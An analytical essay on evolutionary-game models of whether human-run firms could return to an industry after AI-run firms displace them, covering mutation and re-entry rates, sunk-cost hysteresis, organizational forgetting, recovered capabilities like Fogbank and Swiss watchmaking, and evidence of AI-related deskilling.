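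Population size can outweigh even a large drop in how often players abandon a strategy by mistake. In a three-strategy example from Fudenberg and Imhof, the second strategy has a long-run share of 6% in a population of 10. Making its players 100 times less likely to abandon it by mistake raises that share to 87%. In a population of 50, the same change raises the share from almost nothing to only 0.4%.

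Long-run shares are a poor measure of irreversibility. They depend on the ratio of the entry rates, so making both rates 100 times smaller leaves the 14% unchanged but raises the return time from 57,000 replacements to 5.7 million. If human-run firms can re-enter but AI-run firms, once gone, never do, the all-human state is absorbing. The long-run share of human-run firms is then 100%, even if r is 1.5 and the industry first spends 6.6 million replacements without them. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) extends Fudenberg and Imhof's result to processes that cannot necessarily move between every pair of states, such as this one.

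The long-run share also takes time to become relevant. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, note that many biological arguments rely on such stationary distributions and study how long a population takes to approach one. In the 20-firm industry with r at 1.1 and both entry rates at 0.001, the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 8,000 replacements, or 100 years at 80 a year. Thirty years after human-run firms die out, the chance that the industry is all-human again is about 3.6%, a quarter of its long-run value.

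### Stochastic stability

Economists developed long-run shares to choose between equilibria in games that have several. In a model without mutations, the population ends up in one of them, depending on where it starts. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share stays above zero as the mutation rate shrinks towards zero. Miękisz (2018), in *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players*, credits this concept to Foster and Young. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in separate work the same year, showed that small but continuing mutations can single out one equilibrium.

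In models of this kind, players usually choose the best response to what the others did last time. If only one player deviates, everyone else's best response is still to keep playing the equilibrium, so the population leaves it only when enough players deviate at once. The equilibrium that takes more deviations to upset is therefore the one that lasts.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate this with a game of two strategies. Two players earn 8 each if both choose the first strategy and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one with the first strategy earns 0 and the other earns 4. In a population of 20, eight simultaneous deviations are enough to move everyone from the first strategy to the second, but moving everyone back takes 13. When deviations are rare, 13 at once are so much less likely than eight that the population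 spends almost all its time on the second strategy, even though everyone would earn more on the first.

Bergin and Lipman then challenge the assumption behind this result, that players deviate equally often in both states. Players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. With 20 players, the prediction reverses if those in the worse equilibrium deviate 1% of the time and those in the better one deviate less than roughly 0.06% of the time. More generally, Bergin and Lipman prove that by choosing suitable small mutation rates for each state, a modeller can make the population settle in any long-run pattern that was possible without mutations.

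This is a serious problem for any claim that AI-run firms would "win in the long run". People will almost certainly found human-run firms in an all-AI industry at a different rate from AI-run firms in an all-human one, so setting the two rates equal for convenience determines much of the result. Imitation makes the result even more sensitive to these rates. A fixed ratio between them, such as ten to one, makes no difference in the limit in best-response models. But in a Moran process a single newcomer can start a takeover, so the same ratio directly changes the long-run share, as in the fall from 14% to 1.6%.

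In a version of the model where players meet random opponents, Miękisz finds that a small population favours one equilibrium, a larger one favours the other, and a still larger one favours the first again, if the mutation rate stays fixed. A result derived in the limit of vanishingly rare mutations may therefore be wrong for an industry with a known number of firms and a known entry rate.

### Stochastic stability among AI agents

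Chassang applies this theory to the AI-run farms that share output with people and refuse to trade with farms of another type. These farms pass the usual test of stability in a very large population, because a few selfish newcomers can trade only with one another and so disappear. The sharing farms fail the stricter test, which assumes a finite population with repeated mutations, because chance eventually gives the selfish farms enough trading partners to take over.

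The paper's formulas also show how long each state lasts, which the long-run share leaves out. In a population of 20 where sharing farms give away half their output, a lone selfish farm takes over with a probability of about 1 in 2,200, and a lone sharing farm with a probability of about 1 in 1.2 billion. These odds produce the long-run share of two millionths mentioned earlier. If one newcomer of the missing type arrives per 1,000 replacements, an all-sharing population would last 2.2 million replacements on average before selfish farms took over, and a return to all sharing would then take more than a trillion. People living in an all-sharing economy would be more interested in how long it would last than in its long-run share.

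Chassang's remedy is a more flexible type, which shares its output and excludes others only when its own kind is in a large enough majority. When it is in a minority, it behaves like a selfish farm and so avoids the disadvantage that would eliminate it if it kept to its principles. Under certain conditions on the thresholds, as mutations become very rare, the population spends at least half its time in the state where all farms are of this type. That guarantee again depends on equal mutation rates. If farms lose the principle ten times as often as they regain it, the guaranteed share falls from half to 9% under Fudenberg and Imhof's formula.

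In simulations, Chassang gave 100 farms written principles and let OpenAI's gpt-6-luna make their decisions for 100 rounds. Each set of principles had ten runs. Farms with the flexible principles sent an average of 4,334 units of beer to people, compared with 3,472 for farms that always enforced the full set of rules and 3,412 for farms that only required their partners to share. Sharing still declined over time in every version.

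The simulations support the flexible design over 100 rounds, but they are a weak test of stochastic stability. To save time and money, Chassang replaced 40 farms a round and gave every farm a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten, so there were about 25 rewrites for every 40 replacements. That mutation rate is hundreds of times higher than 1/(N ln N), which is about 0.002 per replacement for 100 farms. The farms therefore never had time to settle into the uniform states whose long-run shares the theory predicts.

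## Deriving the re-entry rate from the cost of re-entry

Unlike a biological mutation, founding a human-run firm costs money, and the founder can consider beforehand whether it will succeed. The re-entry rate μ should therefore depend on the re-entry cost and on what founders expect to gain. Economists have several ways to derive a rate from a cost, and only some of them allow μ to reach zero.

### When founding a firm pays

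Suppose first that a founder gains nothing unless human-run firms take over the industry again. Call the value of that takeover to the founder the prize. A founder who cares only about the average result will enter if

prize × φ_H > cost

where φ_H is the chance that a lone human-run firm takes over. When AI-run firms are 10% fitter, the prize must be about 57 times the cost, because a takeover requires 57 foundings on average. Once human-run firms have the same 10% advantage, the prize needs to be only about nine times the cost.

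Most founders also earn something before any takeover. In the Moran process, each of the 20 firms has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one removed at each replacement, so a firm lasts 20 replacements on average, or ten years at two replacements a year. If a firm costs 1 million to found and earns 60,000 a year, it earns 600,000 over its lifetime on average, ignoring interest. For the founder to break even, the chance of a takeover then has to be worth only the remaining 400,000.

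| Fitter type | Prize needed, no earlier profit | Prize needed, profit of 60,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run, by 50% | 6.6 billion | 2.7 billion |
| AI-run, by 10% | 57 million | 23 million |
| Neither | 20 million | 8 million |
| Human-run, by 10% | 9.4 million | 3.7 million |
| Human-run, by 50% | 3 million | 1.2 million |

At 100,000 a year, the firm pays for itself and the founder needs no prize. Most real re-entry would probably happen this way, because the prize is a weak incentive. With two replacements a year and an AI advantage of 10%, a successful takeover takes 181 years on average, and much of the benefit goes to the owners who copied the founder. If the gain is spread equally over 20 firms and the founder owns one of them, the industry's total gain must be about 1,150 times the founding cost for the founder's expected share to cover that cost.

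In this version of the model, fitness affects copying but not closure, so founders could keep opening profitable human-run firms that hardly anyone imitates. This would give a high μ with a low φ_H.

The threshold determines only whether one founder enters. The re-entry rate also depends on how often someone considers founding a human-run firm, and on how the ratio of prize to cost varies among these people. Suppose that someone considers it at one replacement in 100, and that a share 1/x of these people have a ratio above x, so half have one above 2 and a tenth have one above 10. Then μ is 0.01 × φ_H, which is 0.00017 when AI-run firms are 10% fitter and 0.0011 when human-run firms are 10% fitter.

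A change in fitness now affects both how many people found human-run firms and how many of those firms succeed. Reversing the 10% advantage therefore shortens the return time by a factor of 37, from about 328,000 replacements to 8,800, compared with a factor of six when μ is fixed. But if no founder has a ratio above 57, μ is exactly zero for as long as AI-run firms keep their 10% advantage. The all-AI industry is then an absorbing state again, as a result of costs rather than by assumption.

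### Why firms that leave don't come straight back

Founders can also wait. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) analysed a firm whose output price follows a random walk. The firm pays a sunk cost to enter, which it can't recover by leaving, and may also have to pay to exit.

Without uncertainty, the firm would enter once the price exceeded its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave once the price fell below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Uncertainty raises the entry price and lowers the exit price. A firm that enters may regret it if the price then falls, whereas by waiting it loses only the profit it could have made in the meantime. It therefore holds out for a higher price. An active firm that is losing money has a similar reason to stay, because if it closes and the price recovers, it has to pay the entry cost again.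 Between the two trigger prices, active firms stay and idle firms stay out, so whether a firm is active depends on what happened before, an effect economists call hysteresis.

The triggers come from comparing an active firm with an idle one. If the price P has no tendency to rise or fall, the difference in their values is

G(P) = (P − w)/ρ + A × P^−a − B × P^b

where w is the yearly running cost and ρ the interest rate. The second term is the value of being able to close and the third the value of being able to open. The exponents depend on the interest rate and on how much the price fluctuates. At the entry trigger G equals the entry cost, at the exit trigger it equals minus the exit cost, and at both its slope is zero. These four equations determine the two triggers and the constants A and B.

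In one of Dixit's numerical cases, the running cost is 1 a year, the entry cost is 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5% and the price has a yearly standard deviation of 10%. These values give a = 1.79 and b = 2.79. Under simple accounting, the firm would enter at a price of 1.10 and leave at 1.00, but in Dixit's model it enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77. The other two rows of the table use the same equations with a different entry cost, and the last two columns start from the moment the price reaches the exit trigger.

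| Entry cost | Firm leaves at | Firm enters at | Price reaches entry trigger within 30 years | Price ever reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 51% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 17% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 3.06 | 0.2% | 22% |

Cutting the entry cost by 90%, from 4 to 0.4, closes only a little over half of the gap. Dixit likewise found that hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. Human-run firms might therefore stay out long after the price that drove them out has recovered, even in trades that are cheap to enter.

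An owner who knows that returning will be expensive stays open longer, closing at a price of 0.67 instead of 0.77. This counteracts the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but only if the owner foresees the cost. Suppose that owners close at 0.77, expecting to pay 4 to return, but that by then so many skilled people have left the trade that returning costs 40. No single owner caused that rise, so none had a reason to prevent it. The higher cost raises the entry trigger, and the chance that the price reaches it within 30 years falls from 17% to 0.6%.

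A 17% chance over 30 years equals a constant rate of about 0.6% a year, which gives a μ of 0.003 at two replacements a year and 0.00008 at 80. But a constant rate describes Dixit's model poorly, because founders who see the same price and face the same costs all enter when the price crosses the same trigger. Five human-run firms that return together have a 10.7% chance of taking over when AI-run firms have a 10% advantage, compared with 1.75% for a single firm. The usual return-time formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that newcomers arrive one at a time.

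The size of the gap also depends on how prices behave. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the theory to a broad class of price processes and finds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but that the effect of greater volatility can vary with the process. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that firms may abandon them while their expected profit is still positive. A human-run firm that depends on research might therefore exit sooner than Dixit's triggers suggest.

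### Founders who enter against the odds

Some people start firms that a careful accountant would advise against, out of conviction, overconfidence or a simple mistake. A noisy choice rule allows for them. Let L be the net cost of founding a human-run firm, meaning the cost minus the expected gain. If someone considers founding one at every replacement, the re-entry rate is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(β × L)) ≈ e^(−β × L) when μ is small

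This is the formula for Fermi imitation with a net cost in place of a difference in profits. As before, β measures how strongly people react to money. If β is 1 per million, a net cost of 6.9 million gives μ = 0.001, the value used for the 20-firm industry.

Under this rule, adding a fixed amount to the cost of re-entry multiplies the return time by a fixed factor. Each additional 2.3 million makes μ ten times smaller. With an AI advantage of 10%, the first such increase raises the return time from 57,000 replacements to 573,000, and the second raises it to 5.7 million replacements. A subsidy that lowers the cost by 2.3 million makes the return time ten times shorter, as long as μ stays small enough for the simple return-time formula to hold.

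*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* gives this rule some support. In a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks, 96% of decisions were the best response to the current situation. People continued to deviate, but less often when deviating cost them more. This supports a μ that falls as the cost rises. However, the participants weren't risking a career or a mortgage, and the experiment doesn't establish that μ falls exponentially over a range of several million.

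The value of β must therefore come from data on entry at two or more levels of cost, and the effect of an error in β grows exponentially with the change in cost. Suppose the cost is about to rise by 4.6 million. The return time becomes about 100 times longer if β is 1 per million, but only about ten times longer if β is 0.5 per million. Under the noisy rule μ never reaches zero, while under the threshold rule it can, so whether the all-AI state is absorbing can depend on whether the modeller believes that someone will always try to enter.

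### When entry rates differ between states

AI-run firms have founders and founding costs too. If a human-run firm costs more to found than an AI-run one, people will enter an all-AI industry and an all-human one at different rates.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem implies that differences in mutation rates between states can produce almost any long-run result. They suggest that people may experiment less when they have high earnings or long experience, and may make more errors in complicated situations, but they don't say which of these explanations is right. They object that modellers had been adding mutations without explaining why they happen, and so had no grounds for assuming equal rates.

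In the 20-firm industry the theorem is easy to see. A lone AI-run firm is r^19 times as likely to take over as a lone human-run firm, so the industry is all-human for a share of time equal to

k / (k + r^19)

where k is the human entry rate divided by the AI entry rate. By varying k, the modeller can produce any share between 0 and 100%. With r at 1.1, a human entry rate 6.1 times the AI rate exactly offsets the AI advantage, and 55 times makes the industry all-human 90% of the time. With r at 1.5, offsetting the advantage takes 2,217 times. It also becomes much harder in larger industries, because the exponent is N − 1. With 100 firms and r at 1.1, the human entry rate would have to be about 12,500 times the AI rate.

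Under the noisy choice rule, these ratios correspond to differences in net founding cost. To offset the advantage, a human-run firm's net founding cost must be lower than an AI-run firm's by 19 × ln(r) / β. With β at 1 per million, that is 1.8 million for r = 1.1 and 7.7 million for r = 1.5. More likely, the human-run firm has the higher net cost. If it costs 2 million more to found, people start one 7.4 times less often, and with r at 1.1 the all-human share falls from 14% to 2.2%.

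### Do the entry rates have to be arbitrary?

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, answered Bergin and Lipman with a theory of where deviations come from. Their players make mistakes because it takes effort to avoid them. A player chooses a mistake probability ε by weighing the effort against the loss that a mistake would cause. For one of their effort functions, the best choice is

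ε = δ / (δ + loss)

where δ measures how much the effort matters compared with the payoffs. Players avoid expensive mistakes more carefully, but as δ shrinks towards zero, all the mistake probabilities shrink at the same rate. A mistake that costs twice as much stays about half as likely. Bergin and Lipman's reversal needs one rate to become vanishingly small compared with the other, and that doesn't happen here.

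In their own example, everyone earns 8 under the first strategy and 6 under the second. A player who deviates from the first loses 4, while one who deviates from the second loses 6. By van Damme and Weibull's formula, mistakes are therefore about 1.5 times as likely when everyone plays the first strategy. Bergin and Lipman had argued the opposite, that people earning 8 would experiment less than people earning 6. The disagreement is about whether people look at what they earn or at what they would lose. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) makes the same point, and argues that van Damme and Weibull's reply works because players focus on losses, not because of the cost of avoiding mistakes.

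The reply also needs conditions on the effort functions in games where the two sides have different payoffs. Van Damme and Weibull construct a case without these conditions in which a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 1 is far more common than one that lowers it by 2. The usual prediction can then fail, because one player loses only 1 by deviating from the equilibrium that would otherwise be selected.

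The reply seems weak for firms. People rarely start a company by mistake, so Bergin and Lipman's idea of deliberate experiment describes re-entry better than a slip does. Fudenberg and Imhof also point out that in a Moran process, even a fixed ratio between the rates changes the long-run result.

In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi reply with a model in which players interact only with their neighbours. They show that for any given pattern of mutation rates, there is a population size above which the risk-dominant strategy always wins. In a game with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the better choice when half of one's partners use each.

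Local dealing has this effect because a strategy can spread by contagion. Opolot's *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* describes contagion as the spread of a choice from a small group to a whole network as each player makes the best response to its neighbours. Lee and colleagues' result concerns players on a grid, but a ring, which Fudenberg and Imhof use as an example, is simpler. Suppose 21 firms stand in a ring, and each deals only with its two neighbours and makes the best response to what they did last time. If one firm adopts the risk-dominant strategy, half of each neighbour's partners use it, so both neighbours adopt it too, and it spreads around the ring. To get rid of it, all 21 firms would have to abandon it at once, because any firm that kept it would start the spread again.

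A moderate difference in deviation rates cannot make up for that. If each firm deviates from the other strategy 0.1% of the time, the risk-dominant strategy gets started after about 48 periods. Even if each firm deviates from the risk-dominant strategy ten times as often, that strategy lasts about 10^42 periods.

This makes the long-run prediction more reliable, but the prediction is unfavourable to human-run firms. In the earlier coordination example, AI-run is the risk-dominant type, since a firm with one partner of each type earns more on average by being AI-run (1.05 against 0.95). The result also assumes that firms choose best responses and that the industry meets a minimum size. Firms in the 20-firm industry imitate instead, and 20 may be too few. For such an industry, a modeller has to estimate both entry rates and show how the answer changes with their ratio.

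### When the chance of return fades

So far μ has not depended on how long the industry has been all-AI. Bergin and Lipman mention work by Lawrence Blume in which people experiment less with an alternative the longer the population has been settled on something else. Lost skills would have a similar effect, because as people who know the trade retire or forget it, a founder has to spend more to rebuild that knowledge. Under the noisy choice rule with β at 1 per million, a cost that rises by 100,000 a year reduces μ by about 10% a year.

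Suppose that the chance of a successful return starts at 2% a year. The 20-firm industry has that chance if human-run firms are 10% fitter, there are 80 replacements a year and μ starts at 0.0023. If the chance then shrinks by 10% a year, it is 1.8% in the second year, 1.62% in the third, and so on. All these chances together, over an unlimited future, add up to only 0.2. The probability that human-run firms never return is therefore

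exp(−0.02 / 0.10) = exp(−0.2) = 82%

If the chance of return stays at 2%, its sum over time is infinite, so return is eventually certain. Return is also certain if the chance shrinks towards a floor above zero. The table compares these cases with one in which the decline slows, so that the chance halves in the first ten years but takes another 20 to halve again.

| Yearly chance of return, starting at 2% | No return in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years | Ever |
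|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 82% | 55% | 14% | 0% |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 88% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Shrinks at the same pace towards a floor of 0.1% | 88% | 81% | 75% | 0% |
| Shrinks ever more slowly | 87% | 76% | 62% | 0% |

The second and third cases are almost impossible to tell apart over 30 years, although human-run firms probably never return without the floor and certainly do eventually with it. Even with the floor, a return becomes more likely than not only after about 500 years. No realistic amount of data could show which case applies, which is another reason to report the probability of no return within a stated period.

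Mathematical work on fading mutation rates finds the same dividing line between fast and slow decline. Pak (2008), in *Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations*, shows for a broad class of models that a population still settles into a long-run pattern if the mutation rate falls to zero slowly enough and doesn't fluctuate too much. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, finds that a population with changing mutation rates ends up in the usual long-run equilibrium if its starting point eventually stops affecting the outcome. The conditions for the starting point to stop mattering become stricter as the population grows. A chance of re-entry that shrinks by 10% a year declines too fast, so an industry that has once become all-AI may stay that way because of its history alone, even if human-run firms are the fitter type.

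When the chance of return fades, increasing it early has the most effect. With a decline of 10% a year, half of the total chance falls in the first seven years. Doubling the starting chance to 4%, or slowing the decline to 5% a year, would each lower the probability of never returning from 82% to 67%. Doubling the chance of return only from the twentieth year onwards would lower that probability to 80%.

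A decline to zero requires a re-entry cost that rises without limit, which is hard to believe for most trades because founders would at worst have to work out the trade from scratch, as the first people to practise it did. If the cost stopped rising after 3 million, the chance of return would level off at about 0.1% a year, the floor in the table. The 82% is then better read as a rough probability that human-run firms stay away for several decades. Under the threshold rule, however, even a limited cost keeps everyone out if it levels off above what any founder is willing to pay.

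## Estimating re-entry costs from lost and recovered capabilities

No industry has yet lost all its human-run firms to AI, so a modeller has to infer the re-entry cost from other capabilities that people lost and later wanted back. Studies of factories show how quickly experience fades, and therefore how fast the cost might rise after the last human-run firm closes. Attempts to re-create a lost product show roughly how high the cost can get. Old technologies that came back are more useful for estimating the founder's expected gain.

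### How fast firms forget

Economists treat a firm's experience as a stock. Each unit the firm produces adds to the stock, which loses a fixed percentage every month. Researchers estimate the percentage that best explains the firm's productivity. The classic case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that US yards built in large numbers during the Second World War.

Estimates of how fast these yards lost knowledge have fallen considerably. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded in 1990 that 15% to 25% of it disappeared each month, according to a 2025 book by César Hidalgo quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Hidalgo puts Peter Thompson's later estimate at 3% to 6% a month, and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007),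 which used records from the National Archives, Thompson himself concluded only that the rates were much lower than earlier researchers had found, and thought they "may well be zero".

There are good reasons to distrust the high figures. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses data from inside firms, warns that leaving out relevant variables can produce large forgetting rates that aren't real. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, showed that the learning estimates also change once the data include investment in equipment, and that part of the rise in productivity came at the expense of quality. The yards may therefore have had less knowledge to lose than people thought.

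Other industries do show some forgetting. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvements at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and found that forgetting affected 16% of the gains from learning by doing. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, which took more labour to build after the company cut production, and estimated forgetting at about 4% a month.

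The modeller needs a learning curve to turn lost experience into a cost. In the 1930s Theodore Wright found that the last plane in a batch of ten cost about half as much as a plane made on its own. If the cost keeps halving with every tenfold increase in experience, the hundredth unit costs a quarter as much as the first. The next table applies this curve to a producer that makes 100 units and then stops, with its unit cost when it stops set at 1.

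| Experience lost per month | Left after 1 year | Unit cost on restarting | Left after 5 years | Unit cost on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3% | 69% | 1.1 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 4% | 61% | 1.2 | 9% | 2.1 |
| 6% | 48% | 1.3 | 2% | 3.1 |
| 15% | 14% | 1.8 | under 0.01% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 3% | 2.8 | under 0.01% | 4.0 |

The cost never exceeds 4.0, because a producer that has forgotten everything is back at its first unit. The exact rate of forgetting matters much more for a gap of a year or two than for a gap of decades, since even at 3% a month less than 3% of the experience would be left after ten years. For such long gaps, the important question is whether the loss stops at some level above zero. The shipyard and aircraft studies can't be used to tell, because they cover only firms that were still producing.

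Much of the experience a firm loses also survives outside it, with the people who leave. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual paramedics through ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them separate the loss of experienced staff from the fading of each person's skill. Departures contributed twice as much to forgetting as fading skills did.

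These losses differ greatly for re-entry, because a founder can hire people who have left. David and Brachet also note that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, the kind of work most studies of forgetting cover. The factory forgetting rates are therefore probably too high for other kinds of work, such as choosing suppliers or deciding on an investment.

A slower limit is that people who have left the trade eventually retire. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, a trade that stops training newcomers loses half its people in 20 years and all of them in 40. There are early signs that firms are hiring fewer junior workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A lasting decline of that size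 would eventually shrink a trade's trained workforce by 13%, not eliminate it. But a human-run firm also needs senior managers, and in 20 years those can come only from today's juniors.

### What it cost to start again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a US nuclear warhead carried by submarines. The US government made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 officials decided to make it again, but most of the people who knew the process had left. Engineers had to reconstruct the process from historical records and needed a new facility, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

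By March 2007 they had a tentative process, but the material had problems in the final tests. An emergency effort that began in September also failed, and they found a workable method only a year later, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, puts the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay to the warhead programme at a year or more. The $69 million excludes the planned cost of restarting production.

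Lost knowledge was one of several causes. In a passage that Fox News quotes, GAO says the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. But GAO also found that the agency opened the new facility about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and disagreements over safety rules. The agency also failed to test the process in an existing pilot plant as planned.

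The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes too far in reading this as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise, because the auditors report that the agency itself recognised that it lacked the knowledge to make Fogbank. Still, better managers would presumably have spent less, so the $69 million partly reflects ordinary mistakes. The agency says, in an account the Center also published, that it has solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

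Fogbank therefore shows that a determined buyer can recover a capability in about eight years, even after nearly all the experts have gone. It is very little evidence of how often anyone would try. If a private founder faced a net cost of 69 million, the noisy choice rule with β at 1 per million would give a μ of about 10^−30. The government paid because it needed the warheads, so its net cost was much lower than the amount it spent. Nobody tries to recover a lost capability unless they need it that badly, so the known costs come from a biased sample of cases.

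Britain's submarine builders lost less, but their next submarines were still late and over budget. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness survived and kept its only customer and some of its workforce, but it lost many experienced designers and workers between laying down the last Vanguard-class boat in 1993 and the first Astute-class boat in 2001. From 2003 it had help from Electric Boat, an American company that had never stopped building submarines. Even so, by late 2009 the first three Astute boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. As with Fogbank, not all of the overrun came from lost skills, since the builders were also using new design software and had agreed to a price before they understood the work.

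Good records probably make a restart easier. The Rocky Flats Plant, which built thousands of plutonium cores for US nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail before it closed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that its staff still use those records to make better-informed decisions. It does not say that the records make it cheap to resume production, but similar records would probably have helped engineers on the Fogbank project.

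### When an older technology returns

Founders also need customers, who can return to an old technology even if its replacement keeps improving. Wang, Foucart and Wan (2016), in *Comeback kids*, explain this by how closely the products compete. Compact discs competed closely with vinyl records and almost eliminated them. Digital music then replaced the discs, but it competes less closely with vinyl because it offers nothing to hold or put on a shelf. In 2014 Americans bought more than 9.2 million vinyl records, 52% more than the year before.

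In the model, each technology has its own rates of growth and decline, and also loses users to its rivals at a rate that depends on how closely they compete. A rare technology spreads if its own growth exceeds its losses to the dominant rival. Suppose vinyl sales would grow by 10% a year without competition, and that competition lowers this rate by 12 percentage points when compact discs dominate the market and by 6 when digital music does. Sales then shrink by 2% a year in the first market and grow by 4% in the second, although vinyl itself is the same in both.

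Something similar could happen to human-run firms. For example, AI-run travel agencies that talk customers through their plans by phone might put human-run agencies out of business. A later kind of AI-run agency might then sell directly to customers' own AI assistants, at prices low enough to eliminate the first kind. People who want to discuss a trip with someone would have no agency to call, and a human-run agency might have a relative advantage again. In the 20-firm industry, this would reverse the advantage after extinction without any failure of AI.

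Such a reversal would be hard to predict from market research. When the music industry asked consumers about several new products in 2006, a premium vinyl record with a download code came last. Wang and colleagues explain that people then wanted something better than a compact disc, whereas buyers now compare vinyl with digital files. A survey in an all-AI industry could similarly underestimate later demand for human-run firms.

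The model's deterministic equations can't give the chance that one new firm among 20 survives. The evidence is also limited, because vinyl and Lego, two of the paper's examples, recovered from being rare, which is much easier than returning from extinction. Vinyl never died out completely. Lego was close to bankruptcy in 2003 and recovered after returning to its basic bricks, but it had kept its factories and its brand.

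Swiss mechanical watchmaking is another recovery of this kind. Cheap quartz watches helped cut employment in the Swiss industry from about 90,000 in 1970 to a little over 30,000 in the mid-1980s. Mechanical watches then returned as luxury goods and now bring in most of the industry's export earnings. Enough watchmakers had survived to teach new ones. At one company, Zenith, the American owners ordered an end to mechanical production in 1975 and wanted the tools sold for scrap. Charles Vermot, a foreman, hid the tools and technical notes in an attic. When demand returned in 1984, Zenith could restart production of its best-known movement after a nine-year gap because it still had the original equipment and Vermot was alive to explain it.

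### What happens to skills when people use AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight suspicious spots. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a relative decline of 21%.

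This may well be deskilling, but the patients were not randomly assigned. Once doctors had the AI, they may have used it for certain kinds of patients, which would change the mix of patients they examined without it. They also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, about 1,380 in all, and may have been more tired or hurried. The study doesn't show whether the doctors' performance recovered when they worked without AI for longer, which is what a modeller of re-entry most needs to know.

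According to *The enrichment paradox*, students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower in exams without it than students who had never had access. These students failed to learn a skill rather than losing one. The difference matters for re-entry because doctors who are out of practice, for example, can presumably refresh their skills faster than newcomers can acquire them. In the same experiment, a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the disadvantage.

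### A model of total dependence

*The enrichment paradox* combines such findings in a model of skill and delegation. To the earlier equation for human capability H, it adds one for D, the share of tasks that people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, and D̄ is how much other people delegate. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate, at a rate set by δ. Delegation reduces practice, so human capability, H, falls. This widens the gap between K and H, and people delegate still more. In the equation for H, β is the rate of forgetting, unrelated to the β that measures how strongly founders react to money.

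Total dependence, with H at 0 and D at 1, is a stable end point. The paper calls it "near-absorbing" rather than absorbing because the constant ε is set at 0.01 instead of zero. According to one appendix, capability takes about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to a half after people take back all their tasks, with a learning rate α of 0.05. According to the main text, undoing a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice.

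The equation for H gives a much shorter recovery time than 2,000 units. Learning speeds up as skill grows, so capability reaches 1% after 14 time units, 10% after 50 and 50% after 92. The 2,000 figure comes from dividing 1 by the initial speed, αε, as if learning never sped up. Elsewhere the paper puts the recovery time at 77.8 units. If β is also 0.05, people who delegate everything lose 99% of their skill in 92 units, so recovering half of it takes about as long as losing nearly all of it. Recovery is therefore slow but far from irreversible. Raising ε to 0.25 shortens the time to reach 50% to 29 units, which supports the paper's advice to maintain training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

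The best-known result is a threshold for K at about 0.85. In simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with K at 0.85, at 0.16 with K at 0.90 and at 0.05 with K at 0.95. The paper converts test scores into K, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. If the model is right, a collapse of skills should already be under way.

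The exact threshold is not very reliable because it depends on how skilled people are when AI arrives, as well as on how good the AI is. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than they are. In the paper's equations without random noise, people who start at 0.95 keep nearly all their skill for any K below 1.

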